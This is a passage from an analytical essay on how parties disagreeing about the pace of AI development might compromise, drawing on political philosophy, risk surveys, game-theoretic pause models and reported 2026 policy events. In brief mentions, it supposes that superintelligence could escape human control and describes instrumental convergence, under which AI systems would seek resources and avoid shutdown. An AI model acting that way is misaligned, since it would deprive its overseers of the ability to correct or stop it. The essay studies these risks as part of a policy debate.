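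Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An earlier announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill would also direct the US to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere.

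The bill combines two of the choices from the three-option example. Its pause on advanced AI has a condition for ending it, but its ban on superintelligence is a long halt with no end date. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Bostrom's plan is to reach AGI and then pause, but under this definition reaching AGI would probably be illegal.

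Several people who work at the laboratories support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that we shouldn't take the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. As quoted in the Los Angeles Times, neither statement relies on the interests of people not yet born.

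President Trump has taken the opposite position. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Earlier that month he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). His administration has still slowed some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks, and that officials' findings about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release.

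The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a moral case for accelerating AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and compared deaths that AI could have prevented to murder. China's premier, Li Qiang, was more cautious at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where he called for a balance between development and security and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

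The table lists each party's position and stated reasons. The positions date from September 2026 unless the table gives another year. The last column is an assessment of what each party stands to gain or lose, regardless of those reasons.

| Party | Stated position | Moral premise | Factual premise | Material interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Build AI quickly, with few legal limits (Andreessen, 2023) | Failing to save lives is a grave wrong | AI will save many lives | Returns on investments in AI companies |
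| Pause advocates | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set rules (Sanders and Casar) | Nobody should gamble with everyone's lives | Superintelligence could escape human control or help people to kill on a huge scale | Votes, for politicians; employees of AI companies may be acting against their financial interests |
| Leading laboratories | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI favour a slower pace (WLRN) | AI should benefit society; no particular moral theory stated | AI may soon advance faster than society can adapt | Revenue, and keeping up with competitors |
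| US government | Encourage superintelligence and don't rein it in (Common Dreams) | None stated, beyond the value of growth | AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and takeover fears are a hoax | Economic growth and competition with China |
| Chinese government | Cooperate internationally and balance development with security (2025) | All countries should share the benefits | AI carries serious risks, and the rules for it are fragmented | Catching up with the US despite a shortage of advanced chips |

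The moral premises in the table are largely compatible. Someone could accept all of them, and none mentions the far future. The factual premises conflict much more. If Trump came to believe that superintelligence was likely to kill everyone, he could oppose it without adopting a new moral theory. Casar argues that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", and he would have to give up this argument if he came to believe that the danger was imaginary.

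The reasons politicians and companies give are imperfect evidence of their moral views, because both have an incentive to choose arguments that appeal to as many people as possible. A politician who cared mainly about the far future might still talk about voters' grandchildren.

### Why people disagree about the risk

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find the source of the factual disagreement. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

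Neither group moved much towards the other. By their own estimates, answering one of the best questions they found would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. They agreed more about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being. Much of their disagreement may therefore have been about how soon AI could do such harm.

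Both groups were forecasting the same event, so a difference in moral theory cannot directly explain the gap. Values might still affect which evidence people look for or find convincing. The study was small, and its participants made their forecasts in 2023, before the advances that prompted the letter from AI company employees.

Severin Field's later survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found factual differences. The experts' views fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

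But only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts like this. Learning about these concepts might make people more worried, or worried people might be more likely to read about them.

In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of US adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. It also found that 76% of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of US adults. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore reflect who expects to gain from it.

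### What is left for a moral compromise

The Forecasting Research Institute's two estimates show roughly how much moral views matter to the choice of pace. This comparison uses the earlier illustrative figures of 62 million deaths for a year's delay, 8 billion people alive and 100 billion still to come. It assumes that a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, and it treats each estimate as the risk of launching today.

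For someone who puts the risk at 20%, a year's delay lowers it by two percentage points and saves 160 million living people in expectation, so she should favour delay even if she counts only people now alive. For a sceptic who puts it at 0.12%, a year's delay saves only about 1 million living people and 12 million future ones, so he should favour speed whether or not he counts future people. On these assumptions, counting future people changes the answer only for those who put the risk between about 0.6% and 8%.

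That range depends on the other numbers. If there could be more than about 500 billion future people, the sceptic should favour delay on the longtermist view, even at a risk of 0.12%. Many longtermists expect far more people than that. Slow progress in safety research also leaves more room for moral disagreement at high levels of risk. If a year of research removed only a hundredth of a 20% risk, speed would be better on the person-affecting view and delay would be better on the longtermist view. But as long as research is fairly productive, people who think the risk is large have reason to want a delay on either view, so moral differences matter most among people who think it is small.

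A moral parliament could help settle the moral part of the dispute, but it is much less suited to the factual part. If one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.12%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and they have better reason to look for evidence than to compromise. Treating each faction as a delegate for a moral theory would hide this factual disagreement, because a faction's demands depend on its forecasts as well as its values. A delegate who wants speed only because he thinks the danger is a hoax should change his vote if he learns otherwise, even if the person whom the parliament represents keeps the same moral credences.

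Factual disagreement can also make a bargain easier, in a way that the internal models do not allow. Suppose the two groups in the three-option example agree to a safety test, with fast development if the system passes and a long halt if it fails. The speed group thinks the system has a 90% chance of passing, so the deal is worth 0.9 to it. The delay group puts the chance at 20%, so the deal is worth 0.8 to it. Both groups prefer the deal to the bounded pause, which is worth 0.7 to each. An uncertain person has only one estimate of that chance. If it is 50%, the deal is worth 0.5 under each of her theories, and the bounded pause is better.

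Such a deal needs a test that both groups trust. Bostrom models a series of safety tests and finds that people do better when they let the results determine the launch date. However, he assumes that the tests can detect clearly terrible systems but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Once the result is known, one group will also find that it has agreed to the outcome it likes least, and may try to get out of the deal.

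Commercial pressure is a separate obstacle. *Pacing the Frontier* states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, goes further and says that by default it is in the interest of individual companies and countries to go as fast as they can, even if a slower pace would be best for humanity.

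Two laboratories could therefore share a moral theory and an estimate of the risk and still race each other. If both would prefer that everyone slowed down, they have no moral disagreement for a parliament to resolve, but each needs assurance that the other will slow down too.

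## Why would parties who are sure of their views compromise?

An uncertain person has two reasons to compromise among moral theories. Any theory she takes seriously might be right, and she can only make one decision. A faction that is sure of its view has neither reason. It gives its opponents' view no chance of being right, and it can get its way without their agreement if it has enough votes or builds the technology first. So it needs some other reason to accept less than it wants.

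### Pragmatic and principled reasons

May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues that the only good reasons for moral compromise in politics are pragmatic. He defines compromise as accepting a policy because other people disagree, while still thinking it morally worse than one's own. A politician whose opponents persuade her that she was wrong has corrected her position rather than compromised. The same is true if she comes to think that a middle course best balances the competing values, since she would then have reason to choose it even if nobody disagreed with her.

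When a party has a pragmatic reason to compromise, the disagreement matters only because it gets in the way of the party's goals. Suppose the delay group has 45% of the votes in a legislature. If it insists on a long halt, it will lose to fast development, which is worth 0 to it. If it can win over a few wavering legislators by proposing a bounded pause, it gets an outcome worth 0.7 to it. A principled reason would come from the disagreement itself, so it would apply even to a group with enough votes to pass everything it wanted.

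To test whether there are principled reasons to compromise, May imagines a politician called Jane, who holds the best position on abortion and has just won a decisive majority. One argument for still conceding something to the minority is that the question is complex and Jane might be wrong. May replies that the compromise policy might be wrong too, so until someone shows Jane an actual mistake, knowing that she is fallible gives her no reason to move in any particular direction. Another argument is that Jane owes her opponents respect, but she can show it by answering their arguments seriously and working with them on other matters.

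May also considers the argument that a democratic government should accommodate all its citizens. He thinks it can do this by including the minority in its deliberations, without writing part of each side's view into law. The last argument is that terms that bind everyone should be acceptable to everyone. May answers that a policy can share benefits and burdens fairly even if some reasonable people reject it. He concludes that Jane should accept the moral loss in a compromise only if she has to. But he thinks pragmatic reasons, such as preventing the suffering that political conflict causes, can be the weightiest moral reasons a politician has.

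If May is right, a compromise over the pace of AI depends on the balance of power. If the delay group won 55% of the seats at the next election, it would no longer have a reason to settle for a bounded pause, though May allows that it might still have a duty to keep a deal it had already made.

*What does morality require when we disagree?*, one of several replies to May's *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, starts from the idea that we have a principled reason to accept democratic decisions we disagree with. It argues that this is only possible if disagreement can change which political position is right all things considered, in which case there can also be principled reasons to compromise. However, May already accepts that parties can be committed to majority rule on principle. Jane has won the vote, so her opponents may have a duty to accept the result, but it doesn't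 follow that she has a duty to concede anything to them.

### Can disagreement weaken a conviction?

Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, accepts much of May's argument. If one policy is best once we have counted every relevant reason, there can't be an overriding reason to choose another. But Kappel replies that disagreement can change which policy is best. In his example, Adele and Betty have heard each other's arguments in full and still disagree about a moral question. Adele knows that Betty is as thoughtful as she is and that one of them must have made a mistake. She can't be confident that it was Betty, so she should become less sure of her own view.

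If Adele's credence in her view falls from 0.9 to 0.6, she still finds it more plausible than any alternative, so the drop alone gives her no reason to prefer a policy in the middle. She might even think that both she and Betty are wrong. Kappel argues that what matters is how much weight she gives her view. According to his Reduced Weight Principle, someone who becomes less sure of a moral commitment should give less weight to the considerations it supports. The concerns she shares with her opponent then count for relatively more.

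Suppose an accelerationist believes in a strict duty to save people alive today as soon as possible. If she were certain of it, the duty would count for 10 points in favour of fast development over a bounded pause. She also cares about reciprocity towards fellow citizens who disagree with her, as do the pause advocates, and this counts for 7 points in favour of the pause. If the weight of the duty falls in proportion to her credence in it, then at a credence of 0.9 it counts for 9 points and she should choose fast development. At a credence of 0.6 it counts for only 6, and she should choose the pause. Kappel doesn't say how quickly the weight should fall, so these figures are only illustrative.

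An obvious objection is that Adele has changed her mind rather than compromised, which May would call a correction. Kappel concedes that the line between compromise and correction is blurred, but points out that Adele still believes her original view, would still like to persuade Betty of it, and may regret the policy she now supports. He thinks what she should do matters more than whether we call it a compromise.

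For the politics of AI, whether factions actually lose confidence when they meet disagreement matters more than whether they should. Kappel thinks people often should but don't realise it. He makes an exception when we have good reason to distrust the source of an opponent's convictions, and that exception is easy to claim in this dispute. A pause advocate can say that investors believe in fast development because they profit from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, concerned experts and sceptics barely moved towards each other, even though they were discussing forecasts, where we might expect people to give way more easily than on values.

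The political theorist Friderike Spang is more concerned with how people should compromise. In *For a fair compromise, don't negotiate, deliberate!*, she argues that the less a party has at stake, the more it should concede. In deliberation, the parties first explain why they hold their views, then assess what each has at stake, and then work out the concessions. They must be honest throughout. Negotiators, by contrast, try to win, so they hide how much they care and may bluff or threaten, and the result reflects their skill and power. Spang accepts that deliberation can fail too, but she thinks no fair compromise is possible without it.

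In her account, a party has high stakes if its reasons involve important principles, such as its conception of justice, and low stakes if they involve only interests unconnected to its sense of self. A laboratory worried about revenue should therefore concede more than a group that thinks everyone's life is in danger. But if both sides believe that delay or haste will cost millions of lives, both have high stakes and the rule gives little guidance. The rule also requires the parties to compare what matters to one with what matters to the other. This is similar to finding an exchange rate between moral theories, a problem the Nash solution avoids.

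Spang's advice is also of limited use to a party that can win outright. She wants compromises to be fair mainly because unfair ones tend to break down and leave the parties mistrustful. This is a pragmatic reason in May's sense, and it applies only to parties that expect to need each other later.

### Moral trade

People can also stay sure of their views and reach an agreement that each thinks is better than none. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives that name to trade made possible by differences in moral views. In one of its examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports it. If the two charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both donors also approve of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the combined $2,000.

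The trade can work even if each donor is sure that their own side spends money better. Suppose each believes their own charity is twice as effective as the other's. To Rebecca, the two original donations then have the same net effect as $500 given to her charity alone. She should prefer that the combined $2,000 go to Oxfam as long as a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as at her own charity. Christopher can reason the same way. Neither has to respect the other's view of guns or doubt their own.

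A trade over the pace of AI is harder, because there can be only one pace. Ord discusses a similar problem, in which two people would achieve more by working together. Each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly less valuable than working alone on their own. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or one could join the other's in return for a side payment, such as a donation to a cause the joiner favours.

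If failed talks would leave companies free to carry on at nearly full speed, a side payment could make the bounded pause acceptable to both groups. Failed talks would then be worth 0.8 to the speed group and 0.1 to the delay group, while the pause would be worth 0.7 to each. By agreeing to the pause, the speed group would lose 0.1 and the delay group would gain 0.6. The delay group could offer to fund medical research in return. Both groups would benefit if the research were worth more than 0.1 to the speed group and the delay group lost less than 0.6 by funding it, each measured on its own scale. If the research succeeded, it would also reduce deaths during the pause, which are the speed group's main objection to it.

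Ord's main worry is trust. Rebecca has to be able to check that Christopher gives the money to Oxfam, which is fairly easy if he shows her a receipt. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have given it to Oxfam anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust, and contracts can't provide it, because nobody can inspect what would have happened otherwise. If a laboratory offers to delay a model that it was already going to delay for commercial reasons, the other side gets nothing in return for its concession. The same is true if the delay group promises medical research that it already meant to fund.

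Trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord imagines someone who starts to eat meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a company could announce a reckless project for the same reason. He thinks this would only limit the benefits of trade, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. A trade can also be bad by the standards of people who have no part in it. Two laboratories and a government might be happy with an agreement that exposes other people to a risk those people would never have accepted.

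People sometimes trade in this way. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, thousands of voters used websites to swap votes with people in other states. A supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader in return for a Nader supporter's vote for Gore in a swing state. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before any trades took place, and Ord attributes this to unresolved legal questions about political donations. A similar scheme for opposed campaigns on AI would be easiest to set up outside elections, where the rules on political donations don't apply.

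Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether trade could help people with different values share the long-term future. In an earlier essay, they argued that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. They now add that people might still reach one of those futures if they aim for it. Similarly, aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, even though few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine.

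Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, describes several ways such trade could fail. Some groups might make threats and carry them out. A few people might gain so much power that they no longer need anyone's agreement, as might happen if one laboratory or state had the only superintelligence. Or a majority might ban what a minority values most. The summary compares this with laws against psychedelic drugs, which someone who cares only about pleasure could see as a ban on the best things money can buy. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have the same effect on people who want it more than anything else.

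A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two groups that might have something to trade. One wants the future to keep recognisably human values, while the other hopes for worthy successors very different from us. Both want to avoid an obvious catastrophe from AGI, so they have reason to cooperate until AGI arrives. After that, they would disagree about who should shape the future, and whichever group had more power might see no need to trade.

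### What partial doubt changes

Few members of either side are likely to be completely certain. Suppose that people in the speed group have a credence of 0.8 in the theory that favours speed and 0.2 in the theory that favours delay, and that the delay group's credences are the reverse. If both groups simply followed their favourite theories, one would demand fast development and the other a long halt. If they first apply the Nash solution to their own doubts, with the disagreement point at (0, 0), they start much closer together:

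| | Fast development | Bounded pause | Long halt | Value on the two theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed group's demand | 1/3 chance | 2/3 chance | None | (0.8, 0.47) |
| Delay group's demand | None | 2/3 chance | 1/3 chance | (0.47, 0.8) |

A coin toss between these two demands would be worth 0.63 on each theory. The bounded pause is worth 0.7 on each, so it is the natural settlement. The speed group's own Nash product is 0.70 for the pause and 0.72 for its opening demand, which suggests that the group gives up very little by agreeing. If both groups were slightly less sure, with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, they would each ask for the pause from the start and have nothing to negotiate.

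This result depends on how people handle their doubts. If they maximise expected choiceworthiness on the same scales, the speed group still demands fast development, which scores 0.8 against 0.7 for the pause, and the delay group still demands a halt. But doubt makes compromise easier, because settling for the pause lowers each group's score by 0.1 instead of 0.3. The model from Kaczmarek and colleagues gives an intermediate result, in which each group's demand includes a 48% chance of the pause.

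It is less clear that a person should compromise with herself before bargaining with others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt touch on this in a footnote about James, the donor torn between poverty and animal welfare. If many donors like him each tossed a coin, their combined money would be split between the two causes, and someone might defend the coin toss for that reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that this argument confuses moral uncertainty with a coordination problem. They would rather settle how one person should handle moral uncertainty first, and then ask which methods work well when many people use them.

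Another reason to keep the two problems apart is that, as Ord notes, moral uncertainty has no equivalent of the default in a real trade (the outcome if no deal is made). So a person can't learn how strong her position will be when she bargains with others by finding a compromise among her own moral views.

Offering a concession in advance can even hurt a group if its opponents don't do the same. Suppose failed talks lead to a coin toss between the two groups' demands. If both groups are certain, the toss is worth 0.5 to each, and both should accept the bounded pause. Now suppose only the speed group has doubts and softens its demand to the lottery in the table, while the delay group still insists on a halt. The toss is then worth 0.73 to the delay group, so it has no reason to accept a pause worth 0.7. By conceding in advance, the speed group has lost the compromise that both groups would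 otherwise have chosen.

Someone who lowers her confidence because others disagree, as Kappel recommends, also risks counting their view twice. She gives it weight when she decides what she wants, and then more when she negotiates. The effects may roughly cancel out if both sides do this, but if only one does, the other side gains. She can still use her adjusted view to decide which deals are good enough to accept, while making her concessions depend on what the other side concedes.

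### How people bargain over moral convictions

All this assumes that people are willing to bargain over moral issues. Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020), in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, tested whether people bargain differently over issues they see as moral. In three experiments, participants negotiated over policies with real payoffs at stake. Those with stronger moral convictions about an issue tended to bargain more aggressively. Liberals and conservatives also differed substantially in which issues they felt most strongly about.

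Such a link fits the common experience that some political issues are much harder to settle than others, though it doesn't prove that conviction makes people stubborn. The pace of AI could easily become one of the harder issues, since Andreessen and Häggström already write about it in strongly moral terms.

Offering people something in return may make them less willing to compromise. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians to judge hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among people who saw the issue as sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased opposition, including support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced it. If people feel the same way about AI, a pause advocate who thinks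 humanity's survival is at stake might react badly to an offer of money but respond well if accelerationists gave up something they cared about morally.

Spang (2017), in *Dealing with Disagreement*, draws on psychological research to argue that people feel a deep emotional reluctance to compromise on moral values, and that pragmatic reasons are usually too weak to overcome it. Respect for an opponent can do more because it is also an emotion. If Spang and May are both right, the only sound reasons for moral compromise are pragmatic ones, which people find hardest to act on.

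A theory in cognitive science called resource-rational contractualism gives some reason to hope that such parties would compromise. According to this theory, moral judgement is a rough form of bargaining. Ideally, people would do what everyone affected would agree to after negotiating, but working this out takes too much time and effort, so they rely on shortcuts such as fixed rules or imagining what others would accept. If so, a conviction that seems non-negotiable might be a shortcut that once saved people from having to negotiate, and they might be willing to reconsider it in a new situation like the arrival of superintelligence.

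Some critics of the theory agree that morality is about agreement but doubt that people reach moral judgements by simulating a bargain. Others argue that the solutions rational bargainers would choose don't seem moral to people. The experiments on sacred values support the second objection, since the material offers made the deals more attractive in ordinary bargaining terms but less acceptable to the people who cared most.

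## What holds the parties to a bargain?

When the uncertain person decides on a bounded pause, she also carries it out. The delegates in her imagined parliament have no laboratories, so those who wanted speed can't secretly keep training a model. She might lose her resolve next year, but no delegate can get ahead of the others by breaking the deal first. Real parties to a bargain can, and what stops them depends on who they are.

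Laboratories in one country could sign a contract to slow down and ask the courts to enforce it. But antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to, so the contract might be illegal. Without an enforceable contract, each laboratory has to watch the others and threaten to speed up again if they do.

A state can bind its laboratories by law, with inspectors to find offenders and courts to punish them. But a later legislature can repeal the law, and a government that dislikes it can decline to enforce it. No higher authority can force two states to comply with a treaty, so it lasts only as long as each prefers keeping it to breaking it.

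### When a pause enforces itself

An agreement can survive without an enforcer if each party expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose two rivals, which could be laboratories or states, agree to pause. In every period, perhaps a month or a year, each chooses whether to keep the pause or develop AI in secret. The choice depends on five quantities:

- R is what each rival gets per period while both pause.
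- T is what a secret developer gets per period until its rival catches it.
- P is what each gets per period once both are racing.
- q is the chance per period that the rival detects the breach.
- δ is the weight a rival puts on the next period compared with this one, from 0 to 1.

Suppose also that a rival who detects a breach resumes racing and never trusts the other again. Keeping the pause is worth R on average per period. If V is the average value of cheating, then

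V = (1 − δ)T + δ[qP + (1 − q)V]

The cheater gets T now. In the next period, there is a chance q that the race has begun, which is worth P from then on. Otherwise the cheater is back where it started, with a prospect worth V. Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − δ)T + δqP] / [1 − δ + δq]

Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ V, which simplifies to

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The left side is the expected loss from getting caught, and the right side is the extra gain from cheating for one period. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the condition is 1.8q ≥ 0.2, so a detection rate of about 11% is enough. At that rate, a cheater would be caught after nine periods on average, but the long race that follows makes cheating not worthwhile.

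Now suppose that cheating brings a decisive lead, so that T = 30. The condition becomes 1.8q ≥ 2.7, which would require a detection rate of 150%. With the other numbers unchanged, no inspection system can hold the pause together once T is above 21. Other changes to the example have these effects:

| Change to the example | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Inspectors wrongly report a breach in 5% of periods | 21% |
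| Cheating pays 12 | 50% |
| The next period counts half as much as this one | 100% |
| Cheating pays 30 | Impossible |
| Cheating pays 30, but a race is worth -10 | 23% |

The last row shows that beliefs about the danger can help hold the parties to a bargain. A government that expects a race to end in disaster has much more to lose from starting one. If it also thinks that its own secret project could kill everyone, it will value cheating at far less than 30. T is very high for someone who believes that "whoever wins AI wins", which was President Trump's reply to calls for a slowdown, according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

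A state can also fine cheaters. Suppose a cheater must pay F in the period after detection, on top of facing a race. This adds δq(1 − δ)F to the left side of the condition. With T = 30 and a 50% detection rate, the pause holds if the fine is at least 40, which is more than a successful pause is worth over 13 periods. With an 11% detection rate, the fine would have to be about 250. A company could go bankrupt before it paid that much, so a regulator would probably also need the power to stop the project.

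All this assumes that the two rivals are equally strong, that their payoffs stay the same, and that neither knows of a final period. If both knew when the arrangement would end, neither would have a reason to keep the pause in the final period, because no punishment could follow. The threat of punishment would then fail to deter them in the period before that too, and so on back to the start.

The threat to race also has to be believable. Someone who thinks a race would kill everyone might prefer to keep pausing alone, even after catching a cheater. Her rival could then cheat without fear of starting a race. The party most worried about AI therefore needs some other way to punish a breach.

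The least realistic assumption is that payoffs are constant. A secret AI project might gain nothing for months and then win outright, so its rival has to detect it before it finishes. If the project takes a year and the chance of detection is 11% a month, it has a 24% chance of finishing undetected.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is so destructive. They could agree to divide what is at stake roughly as the war would and avoid the destruction. One of his explanations is that a state may be unable to commit itself to such an agreement. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its rival may therefore attack while the rival still has a good chance of winning.

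Robert Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind many such failures. To see why the size of the shift matters, suppose two states have 10 units to divide this year and 40 next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60% chance of taking everything, but the war destroys 4 of the 50 units. Fighting is therefore worth 27.6 units to the declining state (0.6 × 46) and 18.4 to the rising state.

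Both states would prefer a settlement that gives the declining state 28 units and the rising state 22. But next year the declining state will be too weak to insist on more than 1 unit. Even if it gets all 10 units this year, it can count on only 11 in total, so it fights. The rising state can't pay enough in advance because most of the value comes after the shift in power. People who expect superintelligence to transform the world think the same is true of AI.

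The problem affects any plan to advance quickly and pause at the end, such as Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose such a plan is worth 0.8 to both the speed group and the delay group if the leading laboratory keeps its promise to pause. If the laboratory breaks its promise, the result is fast development, which is worth 1 to the speed group and 0 to the delay group. The delay group should prefer the plan to an immediate bounded pause, worth 0.7, only if it thinks there is at least an 87.5% chance that the leader will stop. But if the leader has the speed group's values, it will get 1 by continuing and 0.8 by stopping. So the delay group has good reason to insist on the pause now, even though both groups would do better under the plan if they could rely on it.

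The leader is also strongest when it has to keep its promise. It has the most capable system, its rivals have the least time to catch up, and soon no one may be able to punish it. In the repeated game, this means T is at its highest and δ may be close to zero.

Two things could still make the leader stop, but only for as long as a pause suits it. If safety research becomes much more productive once AGI exists, as Bostrom expects, a leader that values its own survival has a selfish reason to wait. A leader that is a year ahead can also pause for six months and stay in front.

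Powell's argument also applies to the lotteries that the internal models use when an option can't be divided. He pointed out that states could settle an indivisible dispute by lottery if they could trust the loser to accept the result, so a dispute that seems indivisible may be another commitment problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues can let a lottery decide between fast development and a pause because one person will carry out the result. If two governments drew lots and the pause won, the loser could still build the technology.

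The parties could try to solve the problem before power shifts, either by giving someone else the ability to stop the leader or by slowing the last stage of development so that nobody pulls far ahead between inspections.

### Promises by the laboratories

Anthropic has made and revised several promises about when it would hold back. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stronger safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Obsolete, 2025) reported that the company had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

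In February 2026 Anthropic removed a more important promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Detection does little to deter a company that can openly rewrite its own promise. Anyone could see this change because Anthropic published the new policy, but nobody outside the company had the authority to stop it. Employees could resign and customers could leave, but the company evidently judged that it could bear those losses.

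The original pledge was also harder to keep than a mutual pause because Anthropic would have stopped while its rivals continued, which could have left it worse off than in a race. The new version accounts for what rivals do, as a stable agreement must. But it also removes the restraint when the race is closest, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is large enough.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training or technical progress. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

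Embedded evaluators would work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and regards embedding evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to admit evaluators, though Outlook India notes in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that he didn't endorse the whole plan.

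Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October. In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outsiders would struggle to measure this speedup on their own, and it directly affects how fast frontier AI advances.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for giving evaluators access but argues that they haven't given them all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who finds a breach can report it but can't make the company stop. Since the commitment is voluntary, a company could also withdraw access when an evaluator's report would matter most.

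Coordination among the companies faces a legal obstacle. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs base much of their case on the public support that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI company employees.

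Public support for an idea doesn't prove that the companies agreed on any limit. But the plaintiffs' view of the law would make a stable bargain harder to reach. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement. A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to every rival that doesn't, whereas under an agreement each could slow down on condition that the others do too. If the plaintiffs are right, no one could enforce such an agreement, and courts could punish companies for keeping it.

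The plaintiffs' lawyer argues that private agreements among powerful, profit-making companies are a dangerous way to control AI safety. The objection is serious because the companies would be choosing terms for everyone else. Amodei asked the government to mediate or to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

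### What the US government could enforce

At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

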